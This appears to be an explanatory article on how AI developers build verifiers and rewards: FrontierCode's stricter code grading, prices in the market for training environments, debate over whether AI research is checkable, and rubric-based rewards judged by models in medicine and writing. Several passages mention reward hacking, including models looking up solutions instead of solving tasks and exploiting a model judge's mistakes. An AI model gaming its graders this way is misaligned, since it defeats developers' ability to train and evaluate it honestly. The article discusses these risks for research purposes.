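Adapting the tests to the solution deals with problems like get_annotation, since a correct function with another name can now pass. To find other weaknesses, each task's author must try to pass with a bad solution, as a lazy programmer might, and then write an unusual but valid solution to see whether the criteria reject it. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, though elsewhere they give the same figure for false positives alone.

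Some criteria are "blockers", which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A change that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other change receives a weighted score on all the criteria. Developers now also use rubrics of this kind as rewards outside programming.

One C++ task shows how fine these judgements can be. The model has to write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in the project. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through LOG_WARNING and the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line will go there. The project's maintainer made this a blocker, so the program scores 0 even though it behaves perfectly today. The objection is reasonable, although another maintainer might have merged the change and fixed it in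 a minute.

For version 2.0, released in October 2026, Cognition drew on 55% more projects and added 43% more blockers per task. The company also gave more weight to thoroughness, such as finding the same bug in neighbouring code that the request doesn't mention. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the real project merged. A task built automatically from the project's history would have used the merged change as its standard.

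Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, against 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable ran at a very high effort setting and Carbon at a medium one, so their scores are only loosely comparable. At Fable's maximum effort setting, its score fell and the average cost rose to $44.70 a task.

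The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of changes fit to merge. Changes that pass every blocker can still lose points on style, so the share that pass must be at least 49.1%. If Fable's passing changes averaged 80%, about 61% of its attempts passed.

Models are improving on these stricter standards as well. The Decoder reports that between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, its successor at the top of Anthropic's range, scores rose from 69.2% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 13.4% to 29.3% on the hardest part of the first FrontierCode. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and scores near the top of a faulty benchmark have little room to rise. Still, these figures give no sign that quality stood still while test scores rose.

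A second indication comes from SWE-2, whose score fell from 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 to 23.9% on version 2.0, dropping it from third to sixth place among the eight models that Cognition compared. But its lead over Kimi K3, the model it started from, was 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. The gains from SWE-2's additional training held up under stricter grading, at least on a benchmark by the same company.

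### Which qualities are cheap to check?

Correct output, speed, formatting and the size of a change are easy to check once someone has decided what to require. Programmers had already automated most of these checks for their own use, which gave AI developers a head start. But fair tests for open-ended coding tasks still took a lot of new work.

Maintainability is harder to check because it depends on how easily people can change the code in the future. FrontierCode's criteria are a proxy for this, based on what experienced maintainers expect to cause trouble. In principle, developers could check it more directly by taking the next ten changes from a project's real history, having AI agents make them on top of each candidate solution, and measuring how much work they take. But each score would take several times as much computation, and code that is easy for an agent to change may not be easy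 for a person.

It is harder still to check whether code fits the user's purpose, because much of that purpose is never written down. Cognition wants agents to follow unstated preferences and allow for what the user has overlooked, and its task descriptions in the first FrontierCode were about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. Yet OpenAI counts a task as broken if hidden tests enforce a requirement that the model could not reasonably infer. Leaving out a requirement can be a fair test of thoroughness or a fault in the benchmark, depending on what a competent programmer would have guessed. Maintainers can settle this for their own projects, though it takes them 40 hours a task. When someone orders a program for a small business, only the customer can settle it, and they may not know the answer until they have used the program for a few weeks.

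## How do developers decide which verifiers to pay for?

FrontierCode's 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours of skilled work, an average of at least 40 hours each. Cognition had a business reason to fund them because it sells a coding agent. No company has a comparable reason to fund 40 hours of work on a verifier for a eulogy. The investment explanation starts from differences like this one. In its strongest version, people could build a good enough verifier for nearly any valuable work at a price AI companies can afford, and the companies started with the verifiers that suited them. Mathematics and code would then lead mostly because companies paid for their verifiers first.

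Karpathy has come close to this view. In an April 2026 talk, transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he said people can ultimately make almost everything verifiable to some extent. He thought a council of model judges would probably produce something reasonable even for writing.

### The market for training environments

AI companies build some training environments themselves and buy others. In early 2026, Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people about this trade for Epoch AI's newsletter and quoted them anonymously. The interviewees worked at environment startups, leading AI labs and newer, smaller labs. Many of them sell environments, so they had some reason to overstate demand.

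Developers first paid for verifiers in code and mathematics. Mathematics problems are especially easy to supply because they need only questions with known answers, not simulated software. But one interviewee thought mathematics "might be shrinking" as a share of the market, and a founder said training on it carries over less well to other abilities. Coding was still in great demand. The big new area was office software, with tasks such as filing an expense report or updating a customer's record in Salesforce.

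To train a model on office work, a supplier usually builds a copy of the program. In a copy of Excel, for example, the model might receive raw sales data and have to make a pivot table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. A copy also lets developers run thousands of attempts without altering anybody's real records. The interviewees gave these prices, except for the website figure, which Barber and Denain took from the research firm SemiAnalysis:

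| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| Unusually complex software engineering task | up to $20,000, rarely |
| Contract with an AI company | often six or seven figures a quarter |

A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much. One copy of a program can support hundreds of tasks. If a copy of Slack costs $300,000 and supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Coding tasks more often need their own separate environments, but these are relatively cheap to set up.

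SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites. Even 500 copies at $20,000 each would cost only $10 million.

Many interviewees worried more about quality than price. They put resistance to reward hacking first, since a model may look up the solution instead of working it out. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. A researcher complained that many suppliers use AI to hastily build buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training.

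Several interviewees also wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time. At 2%, a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success about 73% of the time. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might drop the task and move on to harder ones. Developers therefore have to keep buying new tasks as models improve.

More money does not quickly solve these problems. One founder said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher asked how a lab could be sure its contractors weren't getting a language model to do the work. If good supervisors are scarce, a company willing to pay for a verifier might still not get a good one.

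### How much is one task worth?

The environment company Mechanize argued in August 2025 that AI companies were paying too little per task. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so this is a vendor's argument, but the arithmetic is easy to follow. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed that an attempt would soon take 500,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, and that a model would make 64 attempts at each task:

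0.5 million tokens × $15 × 64 = $480

If a company uses the task in five training runs, it spends $2,400 on computation. Buying a $100 task to save money would then make little sense, because a poor task could waste the much larger sum spent on computation. Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task.

The $2,400 figure is probably too high. Erdil and colleagues assumed 64 attempts, a number they took from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek used 16 in that run, which would reduce the total to $600. They also used the price that customers pay for tokens, reasoning that a developer could otherwise sell the computing power. Their prediction about prices has been fairly accurate, at least for difficult professional work. In mid-2026 Brendan Foody, the head of the data company Mercor, gave $2,000 as an example price for a legal task and a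 range of $50 to $10,000 for tasks in general.

As developers use more computation per task, the low price of a mathematical verifier becomes a smaller advantage, which should make them more willing to pay for verifiers in other subjects. Suppose a mathematics problem costs $100 and a legal task costs $2,000. If each also needs $600 of computation, the legal task costs 3.7 times as much in total. If each needs $2,400 of computation, it costs 1.8 times as much.

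### What the companies spent

The largest reported budget for environments is Anthropic's. In September 2025 The Information reported that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Nobody has published what Anthropic actually spent, but that amount would be small next to its computing bill, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives for the first half of 2026. Spending $500 million on environments in those six months would be equal to less than 6% of that bill, although the bill presumably also covers running Claude for customers.

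Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to write tasks and grade answers. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which relays The Information's report on a financial document. About 91% came from companies that develop foundation models, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. In July it expanded its environment business by buying the startup Deeptune, as Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. Investors have since valued Mercor at $20 billion, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

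In a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody said that some leading labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, one such lab would spend $100 million a month, about what Mercor took in from all its customers in an average month of that half-year. So most of those tasks must be much cheaper, or very few labs buy that many.

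He also used $150 an hour to illustrate Mercor's costs, but many of the experts probably earn less. He said they had worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter, which would come to $375 million at that rate, while two-thirds of the revenue for the whole half-year is only about $410 million.

The six largest Chinese labs also spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to Forbes. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this figure covers more than environments. Inside China, suppliers ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a single record of a user's actions and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work, according to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). But the model developers have begun to calculate what they get for their money by running ablations, in which they train with and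 without a batch of data to see what difference it makes. They have also blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be messy.

None of these figures break down the companies' spending by kind of work, so outsiders cannot directly compare spending with progress.

### Why programming was an attractive purchase

Companies now have a good commercial reason to pay for better coding verifiers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the annual recurring revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at $2.5 billion and its share of business spending on AI coding at 54%. However, revenue on this scale arrived only after the models had become useful.

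Expert labour is the main cost in many other fields. Recruiters offer civil rights attorneys $400 an hour for this kind of work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Even at Foody's $150, a task that takes ten hours to write costs $1,500 before Mercor adds its margin. Foody argues that people have to write the verifiers in most fields because a model can't reliably identify its own mistakes, and perhaps half the grading criteria it wrote would be wrong. As Mercor's chief executive, he has a commercial interest in this claim, but he allows exceptions. These include mathematics and computer security, where one model can attack a system while another defends it.

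Developers can also produce coding tasks mostly by machine. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, whose builders filtered 450,000 code changes from public projects down to 21,336 usable tasks. Discarding 95% of the changes costs little because they are free and a program does the sorting. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers have acquired failed startups just to turn their private code into tasks.

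AI researchers are also familiar with code and mathematics, so they can often judge the quality of a task themselves. A buyer with different expertise, such as a hospital, would presumably choose different environments. Barber and Denain list direct expertise as a reason for labs to build environments in-house, with AI research as their example. According to Kourabi and Patel, researchers on separate teams drive the purchases at Google DeepMind, and they have focused on coding and computer use, particularly tasks related to machine learning.

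Finally, AI companies use coding models to build their next models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share prospectus as making this the core business plan. Anthropic calls it "closing the loop" and, according to Mowshowitz, claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A better model for tax returns would bring in customers, but it would do much less to speed up Anthropic's own research.

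All these incentives favour code, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Mathematics is a clearer case because few customers want to buy solutions to competition problems, so revenue is a poor explanation for why developers started there. Low cost and familiarity explain it better, and the low cost comes partly from the nature of mathematics.

### Karpathy's revision

Karpathy's 2025 essay attributed AI's uneven capabilities mainly to differences in what can be verified. By April 2026, he had added economics to the explanation. In a post about a talk he gave, Karpathy (2026) wrote that revenue and market size determine what the leading labs include in their reinforcement learning data. In the talk, he described the pattern as "some kind of combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care.'"

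One of Karpathy's examples is a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The best models of the time recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The same models could reorganise a codebase of 100,000 lines. The car wash question is very easy to mark, so a lack of checkability can't explain the mistake. Karpathy thinks labs probably left many other checkable tasks out of training because the abilities wouldn't be very useful.

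Karpathy's other example is chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He says the model improved far more than it otherwise would have because somebody at OpenAI had decided to add a huge amount of chess data to the pretraining text, though many people took the improvement as a sign of general progress. Chess had not become any easier to check, since its rules were the same.

The example is useful because checkability stayed the same while the training data changed. But the two models differed in other ways, and Karpathy was recalling something he had read online. The example also concerns data, not verifiers, because GPT-4 would have learned from those games by predicting the next move as text. So it supports the broader idea that developers' choices shape what models are good at.

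In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, an edited transcript he posted, Karpathy (2026) applies the same reasoning to code quality. He describes the code that models write as often bloated and full of copied passages, and says he repeatedly tried and failed to get a model to simplify a small program. He suspected that training included no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one, and he saw no fundamental obstacle: "The labs just haven't done it yet." The later gains on FrontierCode's stricter criteria fit that prediction. Karpathy was not fully satisfied with the theory, though, and "labs care" could explain almost any result after the fact unless somebody measures how much they cared before the result was known.

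### Is AI research a checkable domain?

AI companies have the most to gain from automating AI research, so it matters whether anyone can build a verifier for it. In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI research, like mathematics, has many verifiable proxies, and that this is one reason to expect superintelligence by 2030. Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the difficult part. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) includes Wu's comment and a reply.

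Wu argues that somebody has to define a metric before a model can improve on it, and that defining one that withstands reward hacking takes data and environments. Wu calls turning vague concepts into something a model can safely optimise "most of the game" in building artificial general intelligence. If Wu is right, Patel can't assume that AI will automate the data work, because that work includes deciding what to measure.

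Patel answers that good metrics already exist. The main one is the loss on text that developers kept out of training. For each token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1.39 if the model gave that token a probability of 25%, and 0.69 if it gave 50%. A program can average this over millions of tokens without human judgement. Patel also suggests measuring how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematics problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

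He adds that AI methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also worked for images. Researchers first got reasoning models working on school mathematics and simple code. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training texts and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can work on without expertise in any other subject.

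Patel is right that held-out loss is an excellent metric, but it measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can be good at that without being much help to a lawyer. His other proposals need the kind of work Wu describes. Once developers train a model on a video game, that game no longer tests how fast the model learns a new one, so someone has to keep making games. Someone also has to remove modern editors' footnotes from the texts written before 1700.

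The study with Han is also about pretraining. In reinforcement learning, AI companies are still paying for millions of hours of outside experts' time, which they would be unlikely to do if their own researchers could write all the tasks. Patel's point about general methods is stronger. If a training method developed on easily checked problems also works on other problems, researchers can develop it with whichever verifiers are convenient. They would still need data for the other fields, but they wouldn't need a perfect metric in each one to improve the method.

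### Does cheap checking attract the money?

Companies may have spent heavily on code because it is cheap to check. If so, the spending is partly a result of the domain itself, and a link between spending and progress doesn't favour investment over the domain as the explanation for that progress.

A founder told Barber and Denain that labs focus on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Kourabi and Patel write that a model can try a coding task 64 times and have every attempt graded at trivial cost, while a single biological experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours. At $500 an experiment, 64 attempts would cost $32,000, and the developer would pay again the next time it used the task. A company considering only the likely return would put its money into code first.

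This objection is largely right about the early years, when developers chose mathematics despite its small market, but it is less convincing about later spending. Mathematics is as easy to check as ever, yet some interviewees reported less interest in it. Spreadsheets were also easy to check in 2023, but the surge in office tasks came later, when models could attempt them and companies saw a market. AI companies are also paying hundreds of dollars an hour for legal tasks, and Kourabi and Patel report growing spending on photography, music and design.

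Spending on hard-to-check work is the most useful for comparing the explanations, because easy checking can't be what attracted it. Foody reports that Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an openly available Chinese model, on 1,800 professional tasks, and that its score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, which means it still failed almost three-quarters of the time. The training used about $500,000 of computation, and at $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost another $3.6 million. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and Mercor supplied both the training tasks and the test. Foody says the model also improved on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations.

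## How can a rubric turn expert judgement into a reward?

A legal memo has no answer key, but a lawyer can list what a good memo on a given question should contain and which mistakes would spoil it. That list, with a weight for each item, is a rubric. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays consistently, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to educational measurement. AI developers now have a language model mark work against a rubric and use the marks as training rewards.

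The procedure starts with a prompt, such as a patient's question. An expert writes the criteria for a good answer and gives each one a weight. A language model can also do this, preferably with an expert's answer as a guide. The model in training then makes several attempts. A model judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the attempt meets:

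reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ ÷ Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that RLVR is a special case of this formula in which the only criterion is that the final answer matches the key, so the reward is always 1 or 0. But a model judge makes more mistakes than an answer key, and the model in training may learn to exploit them.

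### Scoring a medical answer

One question in Gunjal and colleagues' training data is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old, 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The usual formula multiplies the base deficit (a measure of the excess acid) by the patient's weight and by 0.3, which here gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). Correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq.

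The rubric for this question has seven criteria. The table below uses four of them, slightly reworded, to score three possible attempts. All three calculate the 780 mEq correctly. The weights are those Gunjal and colleagues assigned to each category of criterion when they used the formula in training.

| Criterion | Weight | Gives 780 mEq, no warning | Gives 780 mEq, warns of the risk | Gives 150 mEq, no explanation |
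|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly (essential) | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours (essential) | 1.0 | no | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction (important) | 0.7 | no | no | no |
| Avoids giving the full amount without mentioning the risk (pitfall) | 0.9 | no | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.28** | **0.53** | **0.81** |

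The third attempt, for example, earns (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.9) ÷ 3.6 = 0.81.

The last criterion describes a mistake. In the original rubric it has a weight of −1, so an answer that makes the mistake loses a point. With negative weights, the formula can give a score above 1. The original weights of these four criteria are 5, 5, 4 and −1, which add up to 13, so a perfect answer would score 14/13. Gunjal and colleagues avoid this problem by rewording the criterion so that an answer earns the weight by not making the mistake.

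If these three attempts were the whole group, GRPO would give them advantages of −1.20, −0.04 and +1.25. An answer key that accepted only 150 mEq would have given the first two attempts the same failing score, although the one with a warning is clearly safer. Partial credit lets the model learn from that difference even when no attempt gets the dose right.

A drawback of partial credit is that a weighted sum lets good arithmetic make up for bad advice. The first attempt recommends a dangerous dose and still earns more than a quarter of the full reward. FrontierCode's blockers, which reduce the whole score to zero, are one way to prevent this.

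### *Rubrics as Rewards*

Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells training data, so their employer has an interest in the method working. They collected about 20,000 medical questions, half of them on diagnosis, and about 20,000 science questions, mostly in chemistry and physics. Two OpenAI models, rather than doctors or scientists, wrote the rubrics from the reference answer that came with each question. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average.

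They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO for 300 steps. It made 16 attempts at each question, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. The runs differed in what the judge had to work with:

- Nothing but the question and the answer, which the judge rated from 1 to 10.
- A reference answer, which the judge compared with the attempt before giving a rating from 1 to 10.
- Four generic criteria, the same for every question, such as whether the answer was correct and concise.
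- A rubric for the particular question, which the judge applied one criterion at a time, with the formula above producing the reward.
- The same rubric, which the judge read as a whole before giving a single rating from 1 to 10.

The last method did best overall. It achieved relative gains over plain ratings of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical test that physicians helped to build, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Its advantage over ratings against a reference answer was small but consistent. The generic criteria did worse, which Gunjal and colleagues attribute to the criteria missing what mattered in each question.

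So the most successful version didn't use the weighted formula. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, though they make it easier to see why an answer lost marks. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was smaller but in one way more convincing, because that test has an answer key, whereas on HealthBench GPT-4o mini judged the answers in both training and testing.

A second experiment compared sources of expertise. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

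| What the training used | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Ratings from 1 to 10 with no other help | 23.9% |
| Ratings against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics that drew on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer and a model-written rubric, each used alone, improved on plain ratings by roughly eight points. Using the reference answer to write the rubric added another four. Physicians' rubrics did no better than the ones o3-mini wrote from reference answers, which is hard to reconcile with Foody's estimate that perhaps half of a model's criteria would be wrong. But o3-mini was given a good answer to work from, so the expertise still came from people. A doctor can presumably write such an answer more quickly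 than a list of weighted criteria.

In another set of runs, changing the details of the rubrics had only a small effect. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, removing the pitfalls made no difference, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model-written pitfalls weren't very good, since writing one means predicting which mistakes a model will make. An experienced doctor who has watched students make those mistakes might do better.

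Rubrics also made cheap judges more useful. With Qwen-7B as the judge, the trained model scored 22.0% without rubrics and 26.7% with them, close to the 27.9% it reached with GPT-4o mini. The judge's cost matters because marking 7.5 criteria separately for each of 16 attempts takes 120 judgements per question, whereas a competition mathematics problem needs only 16 comparisons with the answer key.

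### HealthBench

HealthBench is the best-known example of a benchmark that paid experts to write its criteria. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI's researchers developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The conversations cover seven themes, and the criteria cover five aspects of quality, including accuracy and completeness. Gunjal and colleagues count 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation and about 180 per physician. Writing so many criteria is a lot of work, but AI companies could easily afford to repeat it in other professions.

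Models have improved quickly on these criteria. OpenAI reports scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for the later reasoning model o3. On the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench Hard, GPT-4o scored zero and o3 scored 31.6%. An average can hide bad answers, though. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance was a third lower, and that models were unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information.

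For its newest models, OpenAI reports scores on HealthBench Professional, a later version that adjusts for answer length. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model itself scored highest, at 63.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5%. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and graded them with its own GPT-5.4, so a difference of two or three points between companies doesn't mean much.

Answers written by physicians scored only 43.7 on the same test, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*. A physician might answer in three sentences and leave out what seems obvious, while a rubric gives credit only for what the answer states, so these scores don't show that the models are better doctors. Still, a model that reliably mentions everything on a physician's list has learned something useful.

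HealthBench Consensus keeps only criteria that at least two physicians have validated. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on it and o3 scored 92.8%, a rise of only four points, while the overall HealthBench score nearly doubled between these models. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Consensus Leaderboard* now lists GPT-5.5 Instant at 94.7%. Perhaps doctors agree mostly on the basics, which models learned early. Most of the measured progress was on criteria outside this set, where there is less evidence that a second doctor would have asked for the same thing.

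### What the other methods need

Rubrics of this kind require an expert to spend time on every prompt, writing either the criteria or the reference answer they are based on. If a good answer already exists, the judge can compare each attempt with it directly. This comparison produced most of the benefit in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiment. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues give the judge background material that the model in training does not have access to, so that the judge can check answers against something more reliable than its own memory.

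A checklist of a user's instructions can be written from the request alone. Suppose a user asks for a 200-word speech for a colleague's retirement that mentions her garden but not her age. A program can count the words and a judge can easily check the other two points, much as *Tülu 3* checked its constrained requests. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that breaking instructions into items like these works better than a reward model's single score. However, a dull speech can pass all three checks, because none of them measures how well it is written.

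Another approach is to compare two answers without giving either an absolute score. Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba built such a judge, described in *Open Rubric System* (2026). It first identifies how two answers differ, then writes weighted criteria for that pair. On each criterion, it rates the first answer against the second from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better), and a program takes the weighted average.

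Suppose two retirement speeches both pass the checklist. The first tells a much better story about the colleague (weight 3, verdict +2), has a slightly less suitable tone (weight 2, verdict −1) and ends about as well as the second (weight 1, verdict 0). The weighted average is (6 − 2 + 0) ÷ 6 = +0.67, so the first speech wins by a moderate margin. Comparing the speeches this way avoids having to decide in advance how good a story must be to earn full marks.

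This method needs no reference answers, but experts wrote the first version of the general principles that guide the judge. An automatic search then improved those principles by testing how often the judge agreed with human choices on about 2,000 pairs. Jia and colleagues use ordinary programs to check exact requirements, such as a word limit. They report better results than earlier reward models on four tests of judging, and steady gains when they used the system in training.

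The number of comparisons grows quickly with the size of the group, and 16 attempts already form 120 pairs. Writing-Zero, an earlier method for creative writing, instead picks one attempt at random and compares the other 15 with it. But if the chosen attempt happens to be the best of the group, all the others lose to it, and the model can't learn which of them came close unless the judge records how much each one lost by.

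### A hundred expert judgements for a search agent

Experts may not need to look at every prompt. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) tried to use a small amount of expert time to guide a whole training run. They work at Vanguard, an investment company whose AI agents search large collections of financial documents. They trained a small model to serve as the part of such an agent that rewrites the user's question before the search.

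Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. Bansal and colleagues turned the explanations into four weighted criteria: the rewritten question should keep the original intent, keep names and dates, be specific and be well formed. They checked this rubric against expert grades they had set aside before letting a model judge apply it in training. The final reward combined the judge's score with an automatic score for how high the search ranked passages containing the answer.

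The main benefit was that the model could learn from more groups of attempts. With a reward of 1 or 0, the rewards differed within only 6.5% of the groups, so the model learned nothing from the other 93.5%. With the combined reward, they differed within 44%. The trained model found relevant passages more often. Recall@3, which measures whether the top three results include a relevant passage, rose by up to 6%. MRR@3, which also gives more credit for a higher position, rose by up to 6.7%.

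These gains are modest, and the experiment is a weaker test of expert judgement than the paper's title suggests. Bansal and colleagues trained and tested on Natural Questions, a public collection of questions with known answers, and the automatic part of the reward used those answers. That part also gave partial credit, so the rise from 6.5% to 44% wasn't due to the experts alone. The study does show that 100 judgements, or about 17 hours of work at an assumed ten minutes each, can be enough to write a usable rubric for a narrow task.

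### Can a model be its own judge?

People can often recognise a good story without being able to write one. If the same is true of language models, a developer could use a model's judgement to improve its writing, with no expert at all. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, call the difference the generation-verification gap and define it as follows:

gap = average quality of the attempt the model picks as its best out of N − average quality of a single attempt

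In the test, two Qwen3 models wrote several stories for each prompt, compared every pair and chose a winner. GPT-5.2 then served as the outside judge of quality. The chosen stories were better than single attempts even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

A positive gap is a fairly low standard, since a model meets it if its choices among its own stories are any better than random. The model doesn't have to recognise a story better than the best it can write. But better-than-random choices may be enough for training, because the GRPO formula only requires a judgement of which attempts in a group are better than the others. The gap is different from the asymmetry of verification, which concerns how much effort checking takes.

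Motwani and colleagues therefore used a fixed copy of the starting model as the judge. It compared each of eight attempts with the other seven on a single criterion, and the attempt's reward was the share of comparisons it won. They added another criterion after every 100 training steps. The newest criterion received half the total weight and the older ones shared the rest equally, so with five criteria, each older one counted for 12.5%.

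The choice of 100 steps came from experiments that trained each model on a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Switching to a new criterion at that point keeps the model from improving on one criterion at the expense of the whole story.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model to its starting version 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, which GPT-5.2 judges, the trained model won 73.9% of comparisons with the starting version, while a model trained with a fixed rubric, in the style of Gunjal and colleagues, won 57.5%. The new method was still improving the model after 1,000 steps, whereas the fixed rubric stopped helping within a few hundred. The trained model won 27.9%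 of its comparisons with a Qwen3 model more than three times its size, up from 1.8%.

The method also worked on medical conversations. It raised the HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 13.5% for training with a separate rubric for each conversation. On the consensus criteria, the gains were 25.4% and 10.5% respectively. Motwani and colleagues used the same 13 general criteria for every conversation. These came from HealthBench's own rubrics, so physicians had indirectly supplied them. Gunjal and colleagues found that generic criteria work poorly, but their four criteria could have applied to almost any question.

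Judging the attempts therefore required no expert, but someone still had to choose the criteria. The method also takes a lot of computation. Eight attempts form 28 pairs, and comparing each pair on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons per prompt. Motwani and colleagues suggest using a tournament instead of the full set of comparisons for larger groups of attempts.

### Where experts disagree

In all these methods, developers buy an agreed standard from experts, and whether it is correct depends on whether the experts are right. In the bicarbonate question, the reference answer calls 150 mEq a prudent first dose, and the rubric makes that an essential requirement. A doctor who would start with half as much loses the point, even if the patient would do better on that dose. Finding out which dose is best would require treating patients and tracking their outcomes.

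Experts also have to agree with each other, and they do so less often on stories than OpenAI's three medallists did on olympiad proofs. In Motwani and colleagues' study, all three annotators agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. The study also cites earlier work in which expert readers of creative writing reached a kappa of about 0.6. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. For a choice between two equally popular options, 0.6 means agreeing four times out of five.

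Some qualities are also hard to break down into rubric items, even when readers agree on how good a piece is overall. A joke may work in one story and ruin another, so no fixed weight for humour is right for both. On one creative writing test, Claude 4.5 Opus judged stories from Motwani and colleagues' model before and after training. It preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of comparisons, but gave them a slightly lower rubric score (40.0 against 40.8). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports the opposite mismatch in medicine and science, where even strong judges with a rubric can favour answers that judges without one rate as worse overall.

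Developers can make a rubric easier to write by changing the question. *QUBRIC* (2026) observes that open-ended questions lead to vague rubrics, and rewrites the questions as specific scenarios with key points that a judge can look for. For example, "How should I deal with grief?" might become a question about what a widower with two young children should do in the first month. The second question is easier to grade, but a model that does well on it may not have improved at answering the first.

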